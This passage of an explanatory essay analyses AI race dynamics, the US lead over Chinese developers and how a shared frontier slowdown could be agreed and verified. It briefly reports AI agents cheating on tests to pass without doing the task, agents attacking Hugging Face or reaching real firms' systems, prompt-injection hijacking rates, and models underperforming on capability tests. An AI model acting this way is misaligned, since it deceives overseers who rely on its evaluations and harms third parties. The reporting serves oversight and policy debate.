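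States that expect rapid progress are also likely to think the race is decisive, according to the same paper. If AI developers think this way, acceleration tempts them most to cut corners when they learn that a rival is close behind.

The size of the gap doesn't have a simple effect either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a risky technology, a moderately hostile state that is behind uses the technology only if it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper, a larger gap means more risk when enmity is high.

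### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, were all at OpenAI when they listed five conditions that help competing developers cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to something in the two-developer example with L at 300:

- **High trust.** Each developer thinks the other is likely to slow down.
- **Shared upside.** Slowing down together is worth a lot (the 32.5).
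- **Low exposure.** Slowing down alone costs little (the −28).
- **Low advantage.** Racing against a rival that slows gains little (the 23).
- **Shared downside.** Racing together is bad for both (the −20).

Changing one payoff can greatly reduce the trust required. If the payoff from slowing alone rose from −28 to −24, each developer would need to be only 30% sure that the other would slow, down from 46%. A fine of 10 for racing would make slowing the best choice whatever the rival did. In the original prisoner's dilemma, where L is zero, the fine would have to exceed 23 to have the same effect. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but many changes solve only the stag hunt.

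They also explain why drug companies, which gain a lot from being first, don't usually compete by cutting safety. Regulation, liability and customers make those companies pay for much of the harm they cause. In the example, such rules would increase the part of L that falls on the developer. They work less well for a catastrophe so large that the company couldn't pay for the damage.

A developer that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and suspicion is reciprocated in the same way. Cooperation is harder when the competition is close, because an attempt to overtake a rival is more likely to succeed. Misunderstandings can also ruin an agreement, since investment in safety is a matter of degree and a developer may unintentionally invest less than it agreed to.

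Their argument assumes that the first developer gains at least a moderate advantage. Later entrants can sometimes do better by copying the leader and learning from its mistakes, and if that is true of AI, each developer has less reason to hurry. Amodei has also tried to change the rewards through Anthropic's strategy, which he describes as a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. If customers pay for safer models, slowing down to test one costs its developer less.

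### When developers can respond to each other

AI developers choose repeatedly and can respond to what their rivals do. Suppose the two developers compete for a new prize of 100 every three months, with L at zero. If one cheats on a slowdown, it gains 20.5 in the first round (68 instead of 47.5). If its rival then races in every later round, the cheater loses 7.5 a round (40 instead of 47.5). Three rounds of retaliation more than cancel the gain, so developers that expect to compete for years can keep to a slowdown even in a prisoner's dilemma.

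*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that racing is always the best strategy, arguing that racing makes rivals more likely to race and that people overestimate the benefits of winning. If a rival would match whatever a developer did, the developer would be choosing between 47.5 (both slow down) and 40 (both race), and the 68 from racing alone would not last long.

Acceleration weakens this reason for optimism. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress could make the race more like a game played only once. If one developer could win permanently within six months, the threat of retaliation the next year would not deter it.

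Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model the choice to pace AI as a continuing contest between two firms. Safety work advances at a fixed speed g, and each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1. When the best model gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. In the simplest version, where the risk is a constant λ a year whenever AI is ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

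| Risk of disaster | What is stable |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not unrestrained racing |

"Stable" means that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. The lower limit, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together. If the risk is smaller than that, both firms prefer to race. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows alone also falls behind. Between these limits, both firms usually prefer pacing but can still end up racing because neither gains by slowing alone, as in a stag hunt.

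Suppose a firm at full speed gains 20% a year from its own progress and loses 10% from its rival's, and safety work moves at half that speed. The limits are then 5% and 10% a year. If AI doubles the firms' top speed but safety work doesn't speed up, the limits rise to 15% and 30%. A risk of 8% a year, which could have sustained pacing before, would no longer be enough. But acceleration would also widen the gap between AI and safety work, which could raise the risk itself, so pacing could become either harder or easier to sustain. The model counts only lost profits, and firms that cared about harm to other people would find pacing easier to sustain.

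Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress. The longer a firm can keep a model internal before rivals find out, the larger the lead it can build by cheating. At intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay in detection makes pacing collapse, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders check internal models.

This is compatible with *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowledge is dangerous, because the two models are about different uses of information. In the 2013 model, teams learn how close they are and then make a single irreversible choice. In the 2026 model, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to the slowdown and can retaliate. An evaluator that confirmed compliance without revealing exactly how capable each developer's models were might provide much of the benefit with less of the danger.

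Better information about compliance can make restraint harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can't restart once they stop, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. Faster detection reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore make early stopping unstable, although a large enough improvement makes it stable again.

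### Which game are the developers in?

The developers' public statements don't settle whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both games everyone prefers slowing together to racing together. The difference is that a developer sure that the others would slow down would still race in a prisoner's dilemma, but would slow down too in a stag hunt. Hassabis's reply at the World Economic Forum is what a player in a stag hunt would say.

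But a developer that intended to race would also say this, because it would want its rivals to believe it would slow down. In both payoff tables, a developer does better when its rival slows, whatever it plans to do itself. Karpf gives a reason for suspicion in Amodei's case, noting that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. A larger prize also means L has to be larger to make slowing worthwhile. In the example, L has to be more than about twice the prize.

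Statements can still be useful in a stag hunt, where a developer needs to know that its rivals also want to slow down and that they know it does too. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, partly because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A promise that a developer would lose something by breaking would be better evidence than a signature.

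Some employees doubt that their companies will put safety first. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 because he worried that AI companies were prioritising competition over safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Such behaviour would fit either game too, since players in a stag hunt also race when they don't trust each other.

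*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, tries to identify the game from the developers' own estimates of the risk. In its model, nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence. A builder gains W if the AI is safe and loses D if it causes doom, which has probability p. Building while the other side holds back is worse than holding back too when

p > W/(W + D)

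If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a stag hunt at any risk above 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so the post concludes that the developers' own risk estimates should make an agreement possible.

That is a good argument for a complete halt, but a weaker one for a slowdown, which removes only part of the risk. In the two-developer example, the risk is 15% if one developer races and 5% if both slow down. If slowing together reduced the risk only to 13%, L would have to exceed 1,225, more than 12 times the prize, before a developer would do better by slowing when the other slows. A developer could therefore believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still race because it doubts that a few extra months would help.

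People may also value winning more than the post assumes. One commenter pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has far more to gain from it, so W could be close to D.

The leading American developers' situation is probably closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, if their leaders believe what they have said about the risk and think slowing down would reduce it substantially. Both conditions are uncertain, and a company's investors may value the rewards of winning and the risk differently from its chief executive.

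### More players and different beliefs

Adding developers makes cooperation in a stag hunt harder. In the example with L at 300, a developer has to be at least 46% sure that its one rival will slow before it slows too. If it has five rivals, and just one of them racing would do as much damage as that single rival, it has to be at least 46% sure that all five will slow. If the rivals choose independently, each has to be about 86% likely to slow (0.86⁵ is about 0.47).

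More competitors can also make the race riskier. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed amount of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. But *Racing to Ruin* shows that rational firms, even when there are more than two, will push a dangerous technology only up to a limit if everyone can see immediately who has stopped. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it, and the last one left has no reason to go past that limit.

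Disagreement about the risk may be a bigger obstacle than the number of developers. Suppose one of the two developers thinks racing adds no danger, and so will race whatever the other does. The other may believe in the 20% risk and put L at 300, but against a rival that is certain to race, it expects −28 from slowing and −20 from racing, so it races too. Reassuring the worried developer about its rival's intentions can't solve this, because it is right that its rival will race.

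Governments are also involved, and some see the risk differently. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. A government that sees warnings of danger as a rival's trick will want evidence it can check for itself before agreeing to slow down.

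## Would a slowdown hand the lead to less careful developers?

Suppose careful AI developers are seven months ahead of less careful ones and hold back for a year. The less careful developers then build dangerous systems five months before the careful ones. People gain seven months to prepare instead of twelve, and the strongest models belong to companies that may not test them properly. This is the main objection to slowing down, and most people who raise it are thinking of China.

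Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to TheWrap. David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Croucher (2026) argued in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* that the United States must not lose its edge once AI starts building AI.

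Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, is often grouped with them, but he mainly disputes the danger and isn't worried about losing a lead. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he said in September, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

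Amodei accepts much of the objection. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". His company, Anthropic, wrote in a 2026 policy paper that democracies must lead in AI. In his September essay, he limited his own plan because of this concern. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his statement that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He thinks Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than that lead.

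The objection combines three claims: rivals would keep going, they would catch up, and they are less careful. A slowdown makes AI more dangerous in this way only if all three are true.

### Would rivals keep going?

Few of them show signs of wanting to stop. TheWrap wrote that China was very unlikely to slow down voluntarily. According to Hsiao, European governments said that halting AI was not an option. In the United States, Meta rejects a joint slowdown and in July raised the lower end of its planned 2026 capital spending to $130 billion.

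Chinese developers may not be able to keep up their present speed, because they are short of chips. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that new American restrictions could delay it until 2027. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, could go from a major release every six months to one every year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power. Some rivals may therefore slow down even without an agreement.

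### How far ahead are the leaders?

The leading American developers are closely matched. On Epoch AI's capabilities index in late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September. An American developer that slowed down alone could lose its place within weeks.

Open-weight models are a little further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

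The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

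Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months for Chinese models in general since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the three-month and seven-month figures are largely different measurements of the same rivals.

There are two reasons to think the true lead is longer. First, American companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this, bringing it to nine. Second, Chinese developers may be training their models for the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions.

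Other evidence suggests that followers are catching up. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated in September that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also estimated that open models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports these figures. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

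In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that China can close a gap quickly even if American companies pull ahead again. In June, Elon Musk had predicted that China would match that month's frontier by early 2027, and Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, replied that it wouldn't take that long, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Tang was right, as Kimi K3.1 Pro passed June's Claude Fable 5 in early November on the index Raschka uses. But by then Anthropic had released a stronger model, and Kimi was still two months behind.

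Amodei's own forecast was more cautious. He predicted in May that China would match Claude Mythos within 12 months, according to gentic.news.

### What a slowdown would leave

In the table below, a six-month slowdown means the leaders reach each new capability six months later than they otherwise would, while followers keep their present pace. The two-month figure for another American developer is rough and based on Gemini's position in October.

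| Follower | Lead now | After six weeks' slowdown | After six months' | After a year's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another American developer | 2 months | 0.5 months | 4 months behind | 10 months behind |
| Best open-weight model, general ability | 3 months | 1.5 months | 3 months behind | 9 months behind |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6.5 months | 5 months | 0.5 months | 5.5 months behind |
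| China, average since 2023 | 7 months | 5.5 months | 1 month | 5 months behind |
| China, counting unreleased American models | 9 months | 7.5 months | 3 months | 3 months behind |

On these assumptions, the objection is decisive against a one-year slowdown by American developers alone but weak against a six-week one. Its strength against a six-month slowdown depends on which measure of the lead is right. The first row shows why a developer would want its American rivals to slow down too, since the two-month gap would then stop mattering.

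The measures developers have proposed are near the short end. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei recommends would delay automated AI research by about two months. That would leave about five months of a seven-month lead even if no Chinese developer slowed down.

### Why are followers so close with so few chips?

It is doubtful that followers would keep their pace if the leaders slowed down, because China has far less computing power than its models' scores suggest. Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The estimate, reported in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but its chips do less computing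 with each unit of it. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow this decade but not close.

The gap in total computing power is also large. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, roughly twice the lead Epoch AI measures.

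The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

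Besides copying leaders' outputs, followers can buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of what the leaders paid a few months earlier, read about methods that worked, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The analogy suggests that followers would also slow down if the leaders did.

If copying always recovers half of the lead that chips would otherwise give, the effect of a slowdown is easy to work out. With a slowdown of X months, chips alone would give a lead of 13 − X, and the actual lead would be half of that. Each month the leaders give up then costs them only half a month of lead. Applied to the leads in the previous table, the same rule gives these results:

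| Follower | After six weeks' slowdown | After six months' | After a year's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general ability | 2.25 months | level | 3 months behind |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 5.75 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months |
| China, average since 2023 | 6.25 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| China, counting unreleased American models | 8.25 months | 6 months | 3 months |

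The table leaves out American rivals because the estimate of one half is for Chinese developers. If followers depended completely on the leaders, every lead would stay the same length no matter how long the slowdown lasted.

How leaders slow down also matters. If they keep building but hold each model back for six more months before release, followers must wait six months longer to learn from it, while the leaders' private models keep improving. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. Limits on computing power would reduce the lead more, but by less than people expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, so American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead.

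The estimate of one half rests on little evidence, though, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3. Followers would also slow down later than the leaders, because they could keep learning from existing models for months after the leaders stopped releasing new ones. And some Chinese companies are trying to become independent of the leaders' models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let the company overtake anyone. ByteDance gave up distillation and accepted falling behind for a while.

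### Are the leaders the careful ones?

In December the AI safety startup Gray Swan published the rates at which AI agents cheat, meaning they exploit a loophole to pass a test without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Open-weight models from Moonshot, Zhipu and Nvidia were among the worst. So far this supports the idea that the leading developers are more careful.

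But xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, although Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, and Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Results were similar on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and 75% for DeepSeek. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, followed by a model from Meta, whose chief executive opposes a joint slowdown, at 39%. On this measure, an American developer can do as badly as a Chinese one, and a company's view of pacing is a poor guide to how honest its models are.

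A cheating rate measures how a model behaves, which depends only partly on its developer's care. Gray Swan argues that a model's cheating on low-stakes tasks "points to larger problems" when the stakes are higher, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. That is plausible, but the results vary by test. Attacks that hid malicious instructions in a document or web page succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the hardest model to hijack, and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia, the easiest.

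The record of accidents doesn't show that the leading developers are more careful either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, whose newest model now has the lowest cheating rate. OpenAI may have learned from the attack, or the cheating test may not measure what went wrong in it. Google has confirmed that Gemini reached the systems of three real companies during a security test, though it says the model stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real.

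Published practices are better evidence that the leading developers are more careful. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would have offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI has also set up a formal process for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Anthropic complains that Chinese companies release nearly frontier-level models without guardrails against misuse, and ChinaTalk cites evidence that these companies tend to rush models out.

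A developer's precautions also achieve less when it publishes a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards. The AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This risk is the best support for the claim that developers behind the leaders are more dangerous, but it applies to Amazon's and Nvidia's open-weight models as well as Moonshot's.

In his version of the objection, Amodei worries about what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI that worked exactly as intended, so his argument doesn't depend on cheating rates. Better testing by Chinese companies would reduce the risk of an accident but wouldn't address that worry. Someone who mainly fears accidents should care less about which country leads and more about which companies would move up.

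### A lead that nobody may spend

Those who favour slowing down reply that this objection would rule it out however large the lead. Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. Amodei also wants the lead to be "as large as possible", but so that there is room to slow down. If every month counts, as Sacks says, then no month can be given to safety, and a two-year lead would leave no more time for it than a two-week lead.

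Qian thinks the anxiety about China is based on advantages that matter little for frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. China trains many excellent researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China's supposed advantage in data is also small, because developers everywhere train largely on the same internet, and about 1.1% of its content is in Chinese.

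Slowing from extremely fast to fairly fast progress also gives up less of a lead than the word "slowdown" suggests. A developer that works at three-quarters of its normal pace for a year loses three months of progress. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last more than two years, even against followers who never slowed down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a similar argument in 2025, estimating that a tenfold advantage in computing power amounted to a lead of one to two years. The Institute for Progress's figures imply a shorter lead, about 11 months, for the same advantage.

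Supporters of racing can answer that if AI speeds up AI research, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability. In the earlier example where the doubling time of AI's research ability shrinks from 12 months to 4.2, a seven-month lead grows from about 0.6 doublings to about 1.7. A country that slowed down just before that speedup might give up a decisive advantage.

But that is also when an accident would be most dangerous. Some researchers at Chinese laboratories also doubt that companies relying on distillation would have the infrastructure for recursive self-improvement. Altman says that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Someone who expects an unsafe model to escape its makers' control would see no advantage in building it first.

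### Protecting the lead

Amodei's plan is to slow down at home while making it harder for China to catch up. He wants the United States to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling, on remote access to foreign data centres and on distillation. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that the United States can control. Anthropic predicts in a policy paper that closing the loopholes would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. A one-year slowdown would then leave a lead of up to a year, even if China kept its pace.

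Better security matters as much as chips, since a rival that steals a model's weights catches up almost immediately. Rivals can also distil a model, which means training their own on its outputs. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around these defences. Code is especially hard to protect because a customer who uses Claude to write software has to see the code and the actions that produced it, and another developer can train on both.

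Blocking distillation would make Chinese developers less dependent on the American pace, which weakens the argument that they would slow down too. On the simple model above, it is still worth doing, because after a six-month slowdown the lead would be 7 months without copying (13 − 6) and 3.5 months with it. In the longer term, however, losing access could push companies like ByteDance to develop methods that eventually let them overtake American developers.

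Controls on China's access to advanced computing have begun to take effect, at least formally. An American rule that took effect on 19 November covers some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Operators who already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that chip and distillation curbs together could widen the gap with China to nine months.

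But the loopholes are large. Before the rule took effect, the Institute for Progress expected the computing power China rents abroad to grow from the equivalent of one million H100 chips in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Trump has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, and his administration had avoided harsher measures, partly because China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Controls also give China a reason to replace American chips. Huawei now expects its next training chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

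### How the plan looks from Beijing

Chinese commentators saw the export controls as the real purpose of Amodei's essay. The state-run Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry also attacked the plan. The foreign ministry called for an "open, inclusive" approach to AI and an end to fear-mongering.

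The accusation is partly fair. Amodei says openly that he wants democracies to stay as far ahead as they can. From China's side, a slowdown on those terms means accepting second place permanently and trusting the leader to use its advantage with restraint. Trump and the Global Times draw opposite conclusions about who benefits from the plan, but each makes it harder for the other's government to join.

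Export controls therefore present supporters of pacing with a trade-off, because they give the United States more time to slow down alone but make China less willing to slow down with it. Huang, who had an obvious commercial interest in selling chips to China, said in October that the two countries "absolutely must" work together because the technology was "potentially dangerous", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Says US ‘Absolutely Must’ Work With China*. If the American lead is long enough, the United States can slow down for the first few months without China's agreement. A slowdown of a year or two would almost certainly require that agreement, on terms the next section discusses.

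### Do the leaders gain from slowing down?

Critics in both countries suspect that the companies asking for a slowdown want to protect their business. Huang suggested that alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks also serves as a sales pitch (Hsiao, 2026, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to pressure from cheap Chinese models. "The lab that sells itself on safety has to say something," the analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap. She pointed out that investors in Anthropic's share sale were being asked to pay for its reputation for safety.

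The leading developers stand to gain from parts of the plan. They benefit if the rankings stop changing, and slower progress would let them spend less on each new model. Restrictions on distillation and Chinese models would also remove cheaper competitors. In September, the best open model scored within two points of Claude Fable 5 on one index at 30% of the price.

Other parts cost the leaders money. Anthropic's measures against distillation may cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. Embedded evaluators and a waiting period restrict Anthropic itself, and it alone bears their cost as long as its rivals don't adopt them. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to reduce American companies' income, although Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily gain the lost sales.

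There is therefore more reason to suspect self-interest behind the export controls and the rules on copying than behind the limits on Anthropic's own research. A company that wanted only to hold back its competitors would have no reason to propose limits on itself as well. But mixed motives are quite possible, and governments could test for them by adopting the limits on the leading companies first and seeing whether those companies still support the limits.

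The critics have their own interests. Nvidia sells more chips when every developer hurries, and Chinese companies need access to American chips and models. These interests don't change the size of the lead or how fast followers would close it.

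## How could a shared slowdown be agreed and checked?

A developer that agrees to slow down needs to know exactly what it has promised and whether its rivals are keeping the same promise. It also needs to be confident that those rivals would lose more than they gained by cheating. In June 2026, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wanted companies to be able to confirm that rivals had slowed, so that nobody could use a slowdown to "jump ahead in secret", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* described this as an extremely complex process of arms control.

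Detection and punishment can partly replace each other. In the earlier example of two developers and one prize, a developer that raced while its rival slowed down gained 20.5. If inspectors catch every cheat, a fine just above 20.5 is enough to deter cheating. If they catch one in four, the fine has to be above 82. A developer that expects a permanent lead might accept any fine, so inspectors would have to catch it before it gained that lead.

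### What an agreement could limit

Companies could agree to limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training run they do, or the use of AI to improve AI, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to Amodei's September proposals. They could also set capability checkpoints or delay releases, but each of the five options has its own weakness.

| Limit | What outsiders could check | How a developer could get round it |
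|---|---|---|
| Release | The products on sale | Keep using the model internally |
| Training compute | Chip purchases, electricity use, satellite images, training records | Rent chips abroad or find methods that need less computing |
| Capability thresholds | Test results | Stop just below the line, or make the model do badly on the tests |
| Use of new models in AI research | Logs of which models staff and agents use, and for what | Describe capability research as safety research |

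A limit on release is the easiest to check, because customers notice a new product at once. The Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI models with drugs, which can be developed freely but can't be sold until they pass safety tests. Such a rule would leave chipmakers, data centres and research alone. But it wouldn't cover internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began.

A limit on training compute affects progress more directly. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from satellite images, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. But The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

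A fixed limit on compute also gets weaker with time. If better methods double what developers get from each chip every year, a training run at the limit will achieve as much in three years as one eight times larger would today. To hold capabilities steady, a regulator would then have to halve the limit every year, and it could not know the right rate in advance. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable".

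Capability thresholds target dangerous abilities directly. In Holland & Knight's example, once a model can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model meets set alignment standards before developing it further or deploying it. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies already have thresholds that trigger extra caution, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), but the companies have no common benchmark.

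Thresholds depend on reliable tests, and models such as GPT-5.6 Sol have cheated on METR's. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think regulating models one at a time will fail, because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They warn of "safety-washing", in which companies carry on as before with official approval, Common Dreams reported.

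The Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes a different consequence for crossing a threshold. If a company's automated research became dangerous enough, the company would get incentives to move staff and chips from the riskiest work to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This is easier for a company to accept than a halt, but harder to check, because inspectors would have to track what the staff and chips were doing instead of confirming that a training run had stopped.

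### The waiting period as a speed limit

Amodei wants a waiting period to draw a line within the range of ways AI can help build AI. At one end are routine jobs that companies have used AI for over many years, such as writing code that filters data. At the other, a future model might build its successor without human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow.

Suppose building a successor takes T days, and the developer must then wait W days before using it in research. The largest number of generations that fit in a year is:

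365/(T + W)

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A fixed wait between generations slows a fast developer proportionally more than a slow one. A 14-day wait removes about a third of the generations if each takes 30 days to build, but only about an eighth if each takes 90. A waiting period is therefore well suited to slowing runaway AI progress. If AI cut the building time from 90 days to 30, the maximum number of generations a year would triple from 4.1 to 12.2 without a wait, but rise only from 2.0 to 3.0 with a 90-day wait. Even a company that could build a successor instantly could produce only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, compared with 26 with a 14-day wait.

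The formula counts generations rather than measuring progress, so a developer could make each generation a larger improvement. Its staff could also keep working with the previous model during the wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude lead to a model that Anthropic can't stop. Assuming, as he does, that nothing advances during the 14-day waits, they would delay that model by 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure, and he wants the car to stop.

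Häggström chose six generations only for illustration and suspects that the true number is lower. On his generous assumptions, six waits of 60 days would gain 360 days, and six of 90 days would gain 540. That is roughly the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, who allows for progress during the wait, estimated a delay of a few months. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers even the longer waits too short, and told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

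Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step and does not offer to adopt the longer period alone. Häggström also objects to this, because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

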